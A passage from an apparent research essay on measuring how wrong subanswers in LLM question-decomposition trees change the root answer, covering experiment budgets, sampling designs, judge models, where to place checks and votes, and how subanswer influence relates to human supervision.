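The baseline takes fewer calls because three siblings have the same ancestors, so one unchanged rerun of those ancestors serves all three. The tree has one ancestor path of one call, three of two calls and nine of three calls, so one pass takes 34 calls. Fifteen repeats take 510 calls, which brings the total to 2,040 calls per tree.

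Finding natural errors may take more calls than everything else in the experiment. If each node's answers are wrong 1 percent of the time, collecting three wrong answers takes about 300 samples per node, or 11,700 calls for the whole tree. An experimenter with a limited budget can test fewer nodes or reuse errors from similar ones.

Linear reasoning traces take more compute to test because the model has to regenerate everything after each step. Sampling 100 times from every sentence in the 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied would require about 288,000 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long.

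#### Dividing a budget

Building a new tree takes more calls than running a new trial in an existing one. Building this tree takes 53 calls: 13 to split questions, 27 to answer the bottom-level questions and 13 to combine the results. A trial that substitutes the subanswer at a random node takes 2.6 calls on average.

New trees can still be the better purchase. Write V_tree, V_node and V_run for the variance that comes from trees, from nodes within a tree and from repeated runs. With T trees, N nodes per tree and R repeats, the variance of the estimated fatal fraction is

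V_tree/T + V_node/(T × N) + V_run/(T × N × R).

The table assumes a fatal fraction of 0.3, with 20 percent of the variance coming from trees, 50 percent from nodes and 30 percent from repeated runs. Extra repeats reduce only the variance from repeated runs, while extra trees reduce all three. The table leaves out the baseline and the search for natural errors.

| Trees | Nodes per tree | Repeats | Calls, including building the trees | Margin (points) |
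|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 3,170 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 39 | 1 | 6,200 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 7,350 | 7.2 |
| 93 | 10 | 1 | 7,360 | 4.9 |

For about the same number of calls, 93 trees without repeats give a much smaller margin of error than 40 trees with five repeats. The advantage shrinks if the solver often gets the root answer wrong, because the experimenter has to run those trees and then discard them.

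### Ways to save calls

#### Sampling by depth and type

A simple random sample of ten nodes from this tree has a 40 percent chance of including none of the three nodes directly below the root. Sampling a fixed number of nodes at each depth is safer. Choosing three, three and four, for example, takes 21 calls per pass.

The experimenter then has to weight the results by the number of nodes at each depth. If errors are fatal 60 percent of the time at the top level, 30 percent in the middle and 10 percent at the bottom, the fatal fraction for the tree is (3 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 + 27 × 0.1)/39, or 18 percent. Averaging the ten sampled nodes without weights would give 31 percent.

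Counting failures by type can mislead in a similar way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed a safety benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions. Responses from online services carried the instructions in 85 percent of the successful attacks, but also in 85 percent of the tasks, so attacks through them were about as likely to succeed as other attacks. Measuring the effect of depth likewise requires the rate of fatal errors at each depth, because 27 of the 39 nodes in the example tree are at the bottom, and 69 percent of fatal errors would occur there even if depth made no difference.

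#### Stopping early on clear cases

Many nodes will flip the root answer almost always or almost never, so the experimenter can run ten repeats at each node and add 40 more only if the ten disagree. If the first ten agree at four nodes in five, the average is 18 repeats per node instead of 50. Five initial repeats would be too few, because a node with a true flip rate of 30 percent has a 17 percent chance of showing no flips in five repeats, compared with 3 percent in ten.

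Early stopping distorts averages. Under this rule, a node with a true flip rate of 5 percent gets an average estimate of 2.6 percent, because the experimenter usually stops after ten repeats without a flip and records a zero. The fatal fraction should therefore use only the first ten repeats from every node, leaving the extra ones for describing individual nodes. The experimenter also has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who tests for a significant result after every rerun and stops as soon as one appears will find effects that don't exist.

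#### Testing parents first

In a strict tree, if no plausible value of a parent's answer changes the root answer, then no error below that parent can change the root answer on its own. Each of the three nodes directly below the root has 12 descendants, and testing those descendants takes 33 calls per pass. If two of the three nodes turn out to be harmless, the experimenter can skip their 24 descendants and reduce the pass from 102 calls to 36.

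The shortcut can fail in several ways:

- **The tree isn't strict.** A subanswer that also appears in a later subquestion can reach the root by another route. A parent that passes its reasoning upwards can also transmit an error without changing its answer.
- **The experimenter tried too few values.** If the parent gives the year in which The Shins formed, 1997 and 1998 are both harmless. But an error further down that confuses two bands could make the parent answer 2006. The values tested should include refusals and answers such as "unresolved". A parent that can only answer yes or no is much easier to clear.
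- **There were too few repeats.** No flips in 20 trials still allows a flip rate of 14 percent, for the parent and for everything below it.
- **Another branch provides a backup.** A parent that is harmless alone may still matter in combination with errors elsewhere.

The shortcut also works in only one direction. Even if a parent's errors are fatal, its children's errors may be harmless because the parent corrects them.

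### Asking a model which steps mattered

The method that takes the least compute is to show a language model the whole record and ask which steps were important. Du and colleagues tested this on 30 mathematics problems from each of six sets. They had three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, write ten solutions to each problem. They called a step *consequential* if there was at least a 95 percent probability that it changed the chance of reaching the solution's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2 percent of the smallest model's steps were consequential.

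Four judge models then rated each step after seeing the question, the correct answer and the complete solution. The researchers scored the ratings by average precision, which is roughly the share of a judge's top-ranked steps that are consequential, averaged over longer and longer lists. Random guessing scores about 0.02. Because the measurements were noisy, even a judge that knew the true effects would have scored only about 0.6.

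| Who rated the steps | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.02 |
| Best judge without training (Qwen3.6 27B) | 0.065 |
| Trained judges, solutions with a right answer | 0.065–0.10 |
| Trained judges, solutions with a wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 |
| Limit set by noise | about 0.6 |

Training helped much more on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps that lead to a right answer, and that the step stating a wrong final answer is easy to identify. Substitution experiments start from trees with right root answers, and the judges did worst on solutions with right answers. However, the study used small models and linear traces, and a step that raises the chance of success isn't necessarily one where an error would make the final answer wrong.

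#### Finding the decisive step in failed runs

Judges do better at finding the step that made an agent fail, although their accuracy depends heavily on the benchmark. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, each with three recent models. In the simplest, a judge reads the whole record at once, reads it step by step, or repeatedly picks the half that contains the error. The paper's own method first maps which steps used the results of which others.

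| Benchmark | Simple judges: exact step (%) | *DeFA*: exact step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 annotated failures | 15–38 | 49–53 |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 64–72 | 76–80 |

The higher scores come from artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only errors that turn success into failure. This makes the labels more trustworthy than a reader's opinion, but injecting errors can leave traces in the text.

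Xu and Gao looked for such traces in two of the benchmark's agent systems. A simple classifier given only the words of one step at a time found 95 to 100 percent of the injected errors. In one of these systems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56 to 59 percent. Small models trained on the labels reached almost 100 percent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. A judge trained on artificial errors may therefore fail on mistakes that occur naturally in a tree.

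Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1 percent of failures on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The share ranged from 0 to 87.4 percent across benchmarks. On benchmarks where the share is low, the labelled step is usually where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step scores well.

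Agreement between judges isn't a substitute for a test either. In Canale and Soulis's experiment, GPT-6 Astra picked the other models' most popular step more often than any other model did, but ranked eighth at repairing runs. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it named the same step only 74 percent of the time.

#### Using a judge to plan the trials

A model's guess is still useful for deciding what to test first. The best model in Canale and Soulis's experiment proposed repairs that raised the success rate by 51 points over the baseline, and the replays separated its good suggestions from its bad ones. *VERSE* (2026), which also combines reading with replay, found that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure much more reliably than it identifies the step responsible. It accepts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds.

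The experimenter can test every node that the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 9 of 39 nodes, and the experimenter tests those 9 and 6 of the other 30. Each of the 6 sampled nodes represents five unflagged nodes. If errors are fatal at 4 of the flagged nodes and 1 of the sampled nodes, the estimated fatal fraction is (4 + 5)/39, or 23 percent. Testing only the flagged nodes would give 44 percent, and assuming that the rest were harmless would give 10 percent.

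## Using measured fatal fractions to design a tree

A designer can combine a fatal fraction, such as 23 percent, with the nodes' error rates to predict how often wrong subanswers will make the root answer wrong and which changes to the tree would help most. The fraction is hard to act on without those error rates.

### Predicting how often the root fails

Suppose node k errs with probability e(k), and its errors make the root answer wrong with probability I(k), its influence. If errors are rare and independent, two seldom occur in the same run. The failure rate that they cause at the root is then roughly a sum over all the subanswers:

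P(root wrong) ≈ Σ e(k) × I(k).

If every node has the same error rate e and every error has the same chance f of being fatal, each node ruins the root answer with probability fe. The root answer survives only if none of the N nodes ruins it, so

P(root wrong) ≈ 1 − (1 − fe)^N.

For 39 subanswers with a 2 percent error rate, this gives a failure rate of 55 percent if every error is fatal and 21 percent if f = 0.3. With f = 1, the formula matches the one Liu and colleagues derive for a chain in which every step must be right. They also show that the success rate of such a chain can't exceed exp(−N × e). With a fatal fraction, the success rate is about exp(−N × f × e), so only the product of N, f and e matters. Cutting f from 1 to 0.3 helps as much as cutting the error rate from 2 to 0.6 percent. If the estimate f = 0.3 had a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points, the predicted failure rate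 could be anywhere between 16 and 25 percent.

The formula treats errors as independent, although nodes that share a model or a source tend to fail together. It also uses influences measured with every other subanswer correct, even for runs where another subanswer is wrong. It requires substitutes that resemble the solver's own mistakes, and it leaves out failures caused by badly chosen subquestions.

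The root step can also fail when all its subanswers are right. If it does so with probability r, the total becomes

P(root wrong) ≈ 1 − (1 − r)(1 − fe)^N.

With r = 2 percent and f = 0.3, the failure rate rises from 20.9 to 22.5 percent. Improving the subanswers cannot bring the failure rate below r. Baseline reruns of the root step give a slightly low estimate of r, because the experimenter kept only trees in which that step had already succeeded once.

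In *JOVE* (2026), a system that runs and checks networks of subtasks, the final answer was still wrong 12.7 percent of the time when a checker labelled all five of the nodes it examined as correct. The causes could include errors in the final step, bad subquestions and wrong subanswers that the checker missed. Nobody can separate these causes because the benchmarks did not include correct answers for the subtasks.

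### Influence at different depths

An average fatal fraction can't be carried over from one tree to a deeper one. Suppose every parent has b children, and passes on an error from any one of them with probability s. An error k levels below the root has to get through k combining steps, so its influence is s^k. There are b^k nodes at that level. The expected number of *fatal positions*, meaning nodes where an error would be fatal, is therefore

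F = bs + (bs)² + … + (bs)^d

for a tree with d levels below the root. The table shows a tree with three children per parent.

| Level below the root | Nodes | Influence, s = 0.6 | Fatal positions, s = 0.6 | Influence, s = 0.3 | Fatal positions, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.36 | 3.2 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.22 | 5.8 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Total | 39 | | 10.9 | | 2.4 |

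With s = 0.6, the average fatal fraction in a three-level tree is 10.9/39, or 28 percent. Adding a fourth level would raise the number of fatal positions to 21.4 and the number of subanswers to 120, so the average would fall to 18 percent. Someone who applied the 28 percent measured in three-level trees to four-level ones would predict that the root fails 49 percent of the time at a 2 percent error rate, while using the influence at each depth gives 35 percent. A report should therefore state f separately for each level.

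When bs is above 1, each new level of the tree adds more fatal positions than the last, and the total grows without limit. When bs is below 1, each new level adds fewer, and the total never exceeds bs/(1 − bs). With three children per parent, the threshold is s = 1/3, and the limit for s = 0.3 is 9. A tree of this kind with six levels has 1,092 subanswers, of which about 74 are fatal if s = 0.6 but only about 4 if s = 0.3.

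The same kind of threshold applies to correct information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* models how many of the findings at the bottom of a tree reach the root. If each parent with b children keeps each finding with probability 1/b, one finding reaches the root on average, whatever the shape of the tree. A parent that loses most of what it receives stops both errors and useful findings, so a low s isn't always an improvement.

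In a real tree, s probably varies from level to level. An experimenter can test this by substituting answers at several depths. If influence is 0.6 just below the root but 0.4 at the third level, instead of the 0.22 expected with a constant s, the parents are worse at stopping errors that have already passed through another step.

### Influence in Boolean functions

The term "influence" comes from the study of Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Garban and Steif (2011), in *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation*, call an input *pivotal* if flipping it alone changes the output. An input's influence is the probability that it is pivotal when the inputs are random. The total influence is the sum of the inputs' influences, which equals the expected number of pivotal inputs. If the inputs are subanswers and the output is the root answer,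 the total influence is the expected number of fatal positions, averaged over questions.

Many subanswers are years or names, which can't be flipped. *Every decision tree has an influential variable* defines influence by redrawing an input from its own distribution instead, which works for any kind of value. Inserting the solver's natural errors is similar, except that the new value is always wrong.

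The Margulis–Russo formula, which Garban and Steif describe, links influence to the sum at the start of this section. If additional errors never repair the root answer, a small increase in the nodes' error rate raises the root's failure rate by about that increase times the total influence. With 10.9 fatal positions and very few errors, each extra 0.1 percentage point of node error adds about 1.1 points of root failure. The condition fails when errors cancel, as 1,400 and 292 do in the multiplication tree.

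Engineers use a related measure for the parts of a machine, called *Birnbaum importance*. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) defines it as the probability that a system works when a part works, minus the probability that it works when the part fails. The other parts fail at their usual rates, so backups get some weight. If a root needs only one of two sources and each check is wrong 5 percent of the time, each check has an importance of 0.05, whereas substituting one answer while holding the other right gives zero.

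#### What a majority does to errors

A majority vote can suppress errors or multiply them. Suppose a parent takes the majority of three answers to unrelated questions, each equally likely to be yes or no. A given answer is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. So s = 0.5 and bs = 1.5, which is above the threshold. *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* makes the same calculation, showing that switching each input with a small probability p changes the output with probability 1.5p. But if the three answers are copies of one answer, the other two always agree, so an error in a single copy doesn't change the majority.

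Suppose a parent's answer follows by a fixed rule from independent yes-or-no subanswers, and the parent's answer and each subanswer are equally likely to be yes or no. A general inequality in Garban and Steif then implies that the total influence is at least 1, so bs can't fall below 1. If an experimenter measures a much lower value, at least one of these conditions fails. The subanswers may overlap, the answers may be lopsided, or the parent may be getting information from somewhere else.

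### Where to put checks

A perfect check at a node lowers the root failure rate by the node's error rate times its influence. This reduction is 2 percentage points for a node with a 10 percent error rate and an influence of 0.2, and 0.9 percentage points for a node with a 1 percent error rate and an influence of 0.9. The experimenter should therefore check the more error-prone node first. If the checks require different amounts of resources, the experimenter should divide each reduction by the resources its check requires.

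The case for checking the error-prone node is even stronger when checks are imperfect. Suppose a check corrects 80 percent of wrong answers but spoils 1 percent of right ones, and the spoiled answers are as harmful as natural errors. At the error-prone node, the check prevents 1.6 points of root failure and adds 0.2. At the reliable node, it prevents 0.7 points and adds 0.9, so it makes root failure more likely overall.

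A check near the root catches more errors than one lower in the tree. In the three-level tree with s = 0.6 and a 2 percent error rate, a node just below the root gives a wrong answer in about 12 percent of runs, because it also inherits errors from the nodes below it. A perfect check there lowers the root's failure rate by about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for a perfect check at a bottom node.

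However, errors may be harder to recognise by the time they get there. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain of four agents that turned company filings into a report, each seeing only the previous agent's output. They altered 346 figures after the first stage. In one version, a program compared the numbers with reference data at every handoff and passed on corrections. In another, it checked only the finished report.

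| Checking | Altered figures that survived (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7 |
| Finished report only | 58.4 |
| Every handoff | 16.2 |

The final check could not lead to any corrections because no agent came after it. The comparison therefore shows the value of being able to act on a check more than the value of checking early. But in about a third of the cases that the program caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one.

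The three handoff checks caught 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent of the 346 errors. Singh and Pawar conclude that an error is almost beyond recovery once it has become part of a narrative. But the earlier checks had removed most of the errors, and only 24.6 percent remained in the text that the last check examined. The last check therefore caught about 43 percent of the errors still present, compared with 78 percent for the first, which is a much smaller decline than the drop from 75.4 to 10.7 percent.

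If these catch rates applied to the three-level tree, checking all 27 bottom nodes would reduce root failure by about 9 points, and checking only the three nodes just below the root would reduce it by about as much. Checking the higher nodes would be better unless each check took more than nine times as much work, which is possible because they verify answers to harder questions. The rates come from a linear chain and from numbers with known correct values, so this example illustrates the calculation but doesn't establish which level is best to check in another tree.

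*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) works out when it pays to check what a node receives. Such a check is worthwhile if

cost of the check ≤ L × (1 − g) × μ × ρ,

where L is the loss from a wrong output, g is the chance that the node makes its own error, μ is the chance that its input is wrong, and ρ is the share of input errors that the check removes. With a loss of $10, g = 2 percent, μ = 5 percent and ρ = 80 percent, the check is worth up to 39 cents. In a tree, the experimenter should also multiply by the node's influence. Checking the inputs does nothing about errors that the node makes itself, so it is of little use where those dominate. And because checks further down reduce μ, the experimenter has to recalculate after adding each one.

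*JOVE* chooses which nodes to check by cost and by how much a check would reveal about the quality of the work. On a set of multi-step questions, it was 7.0 points more accurate than the best policy that chose nodes at random. Frequent checks used up money that could have paid for stronger models. This result supports checking selectively, but it doesn't test choosing nodes by their influence. *Sherlock* is closer to the approach described here. It injects faults to measure each node's effect on the final output, uses those measurements to decide where to place checks, and learns which kind of check gives the most accuracy for its cost.

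The kind of check also matters. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of agent workflows, finds that checks help most when they use few resources and test something meaningful, as unit tests do for code. Running them before a resource-intensive step can also keep the system from building on failed work.

### Where to repeat a subquestion

If a node is wrong 2 percent of the time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong with probability

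3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012,

or about 0.12 percent. At a node with an influence of 0.9, this removes about 1.7 points of root failure for two extra calls. At one with an influence of 0.03, it removes about 0.06 points. The gain is smaller if the errors have a shared cause.

Meyerson and colleagues had to repeat every step of their million-step puzzle because every error would have been fatal. Most steps finished quickly, but a few needed more than five rounds of voting, which suggests that errors were more common on some steps than others. A designer who knows how much each node in a tree influences the final answer can limit voting to the nodes where an error is likely to be fatal.

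Counting the votes in code is best. If a model instead reads the three answers and picks one, and it errs 1 percent of the time, it will add far more errors than the 0.12 percent that the vote lets through. The theory of unreliable circuits contains a more extreme version of this problem. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) reports that in a design by John von Neumann, three-way majority voting stops controlling errors once each voting component is itself wrong a sixth of the time.

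#### Faulty agents in three kinds of team

An early experiment with teams of agents is better evidence for redundancy than for hierarchy, though it is sometimes read as an argument for the latter. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging text.

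| Structure | Average fall in performance (points) |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.5 |
| Flat | 10.5 |
| Linear | 23.7 |

The hierarchical teams weren't decomposition trees in the sense used here; one, for example, had two debaters and a judge. The researchers attribute the teams' resilience to a higher-level agent that saw several answers to the same subtask, whereas a parent in a decomposition tree usually sees answers to different questions. The mix of tasks may also have exaggerated the differences between team structures. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, but one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming, the task on which faults did the most harm.

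The experiment also tried telling agents in the weaker structures to challenge what they received, and adding an inspector that corrected messages. In a programming team with a linear structure, a faulty agent reduced accuracy from 76.2 to 43.3 percent, and using both remedies raised it to 75.0 percent. Faults in agents that gave instructions did more harm than faults in agents that carried them out. In one team, accuracy was 22.0 percent with a faulty product manager and 26.8 percent with a faulty programmer. This is another reason to test the steps that split questions as well as the subanswers.

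More recent work also favours a coordinator that checks results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Relative to a single agent, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator still amplified them 4.4 times. Adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already exceeded about 45 percent accuracy. The regression behind these patterns explained only 37 percent of the variation in held-out data, so the 45 percent figure is a good reason to test a single agent for comparison but is too uncertain to use as a rule for choosing a design.

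### Removing nodes and levels

A node with no measured influence may still be needed, because substituting a wrong answer doesn't show what happens when the answer is missing. The node may be a backup, or its correct answer may help the parent even though the parent rejects wrong ones. A better test is to run the whole tree with and without the node on the same questions. If accuracy doesn't fall without the node, it can be removed. Nodes that look dispensable should also be removed together in a final test, because each may be a backup for another.

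*Learning What to Skip* (2026) uses counterfactual tests to decide which remaining parts of an agent workflow are worth running. It distinguishes safe redundancy from cases where several components agree because they share a mistake. Early agreement between siblings is therefore a poor reason to skip the rest, unless tests have shown that siblings that agree are usually right.

Removing a whole level can save more findings than removing single nodes. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* estimates that each extra level keeps only about 54 percent of the findings. It multiplies the 57 percent of single search results that an agent carried into its next turn by the roughly 94 percent of instructions between agents that were understood as intended in a separate dataset. The 57 percent figure is probably too low, because it counts results that the agent had no use for as losses.

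In the same model, extra levels help because the root receives fewer items and so fewer errors. Balancing this against the lost findings gives an optimum of two or three levels for typical tasks. But the model treats any wrong item in the root's context as a complete failure, which the paper calls too harsh. A measured fatal fraction could replace that assumption.

The correction might be large. In a version of the model that includes the cost of running agents, a 4.6 percent error rate implies that nearly every session should delegate work, but only 7.8 percent of the recorded sessions did. The model would match the recorded sessions if the effective error rate were below about 0.01 percent, which would require a fatal fraction of about 0.2 percent. A fraction that low seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the people who built those systems may also not have chosen the best structure.

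### When code should combine the answers

Code makes no arithmetic mistakes, but it passes on every error that its rule lets through. Suppose a parent adds three numbers, each wrong 2 percent of the time. If code does the addition, the sum is wrong about 6 percent of the time. A model that follows 60 percent of the wrong inputs and corrects the rest gives a wrong sum about 3.6 percent of the time, plus any errors it makes in combining the numbers. Code is therefore the better choice if the model makes its own errors more than 2.4 percent of the time. If each input is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, the break-even point falls to 0.6 percent.

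Somov and colleagues found that models' failure to follow edited intermediate answers largely disappeared when a tool applied the rule. Having a tool apply the rule helps when someone has corrected a subanswer but hurts when a subanswer is wrong. Code works best when the subanswers are reliable and the rule is exact. A designer can also have code compute the answer and a model check the inputs for contradictions, with any objection recorded as a separate node.

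### Accuracy and supervision

Low influence, treated so far as an advantage, can be a defect for someone who wants to supervise an AI system by checking its subanswers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat it as a good sign when an inserted mistake changes the final answer, because the change suggests that the model used its stated reasoning. If the root step ignores the subanswers, checking them gives no assurance about the root answer, and correcting them may not change it.

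The case for giving subanswers little influence on the final answer is that mistakes are inevitable and nobody can check everything, so the parent's own knowledge of the subject is one more safeguard. Factored decomposition, whose final answers depended most on the subanswers, was also less accurate than ordinary chain of thought.

Whether anyone checks the subanswers largely determines which view is right for a given tree. Suppose one parent exactly follows its three subanswers, each of which is wrong 2 percent of the time. Another parent ignores its subanswers and answers directly, with a 3 percent error rate.

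| Parent | Root wrong, no review (%) | Root wrong, reviewer corrects 90% of wrong subanswers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its subanswers | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Ignores them | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The parent that ignores its subanswers is better without a reviewer but five times worse with one. People can also measure its 3 percent error rate only on questions whose answers they already know, while the purpose of decomposition was to supervise work on questions whose answers they don't know.

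Dependence on subanswers isn't enough for supervision, because the subanswers may be biased. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this by adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to each question. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 points with subquestions answered in one context, and 9.2 points with subquestions answered separately. The single-context version depended on its subanswers much more than chain of thought did, but the suggestion lowered its accuracy more. Separate contexts probably helped because most subquestions didn't contain the suggestion. When the bias came from worked examples whose correct answer was always "A", the three methods hardly differed.

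An experimenter who measures a low influence therefore has to find out where it comes from.

| Source of the low influence | Measurement that identifies it | Does checking subanswers still help? |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer doesn't matter under the combining rule | The reference answer is right | Yes |
| Other nodes give the same information | Corrupting all the copies together changes the root answer | Yes, if the reviewer looks for shared mistakes |
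| An ancestor checks its inputs | It names the error and gives a reason, and it accepts correct replacements | Yes, if the reviewer also reads the objections |
| An ancestor ignores its inputs | It does as well with no subanswers, or follows the wrong one once the question and working are hidden | Very little |

The experiment should also include failed runs in which a wrong subanswer is replaced with the right one. An experimenter who only inserts errors can't tell from the root answer alone whether a parent checks its inputs or ignores them. A parent that checks its inputs should reject wrong answers and accept corrections, while one that ignores them follows neither and one that copies them follows both.

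A designer can often keep each subanswer's influence low without giving up supervision by making the redundancy explicit in the tree. In the example with three subanswers, the designer could ask each subquestion three times, then use code to take each majority and combine the results. Anyone could trace the root's answer through the tree, and if the errors were independent, that answer would be wrong about 0.4 percent of the time even without a reviewer. This takes nine calls for the subanswers instead of three.
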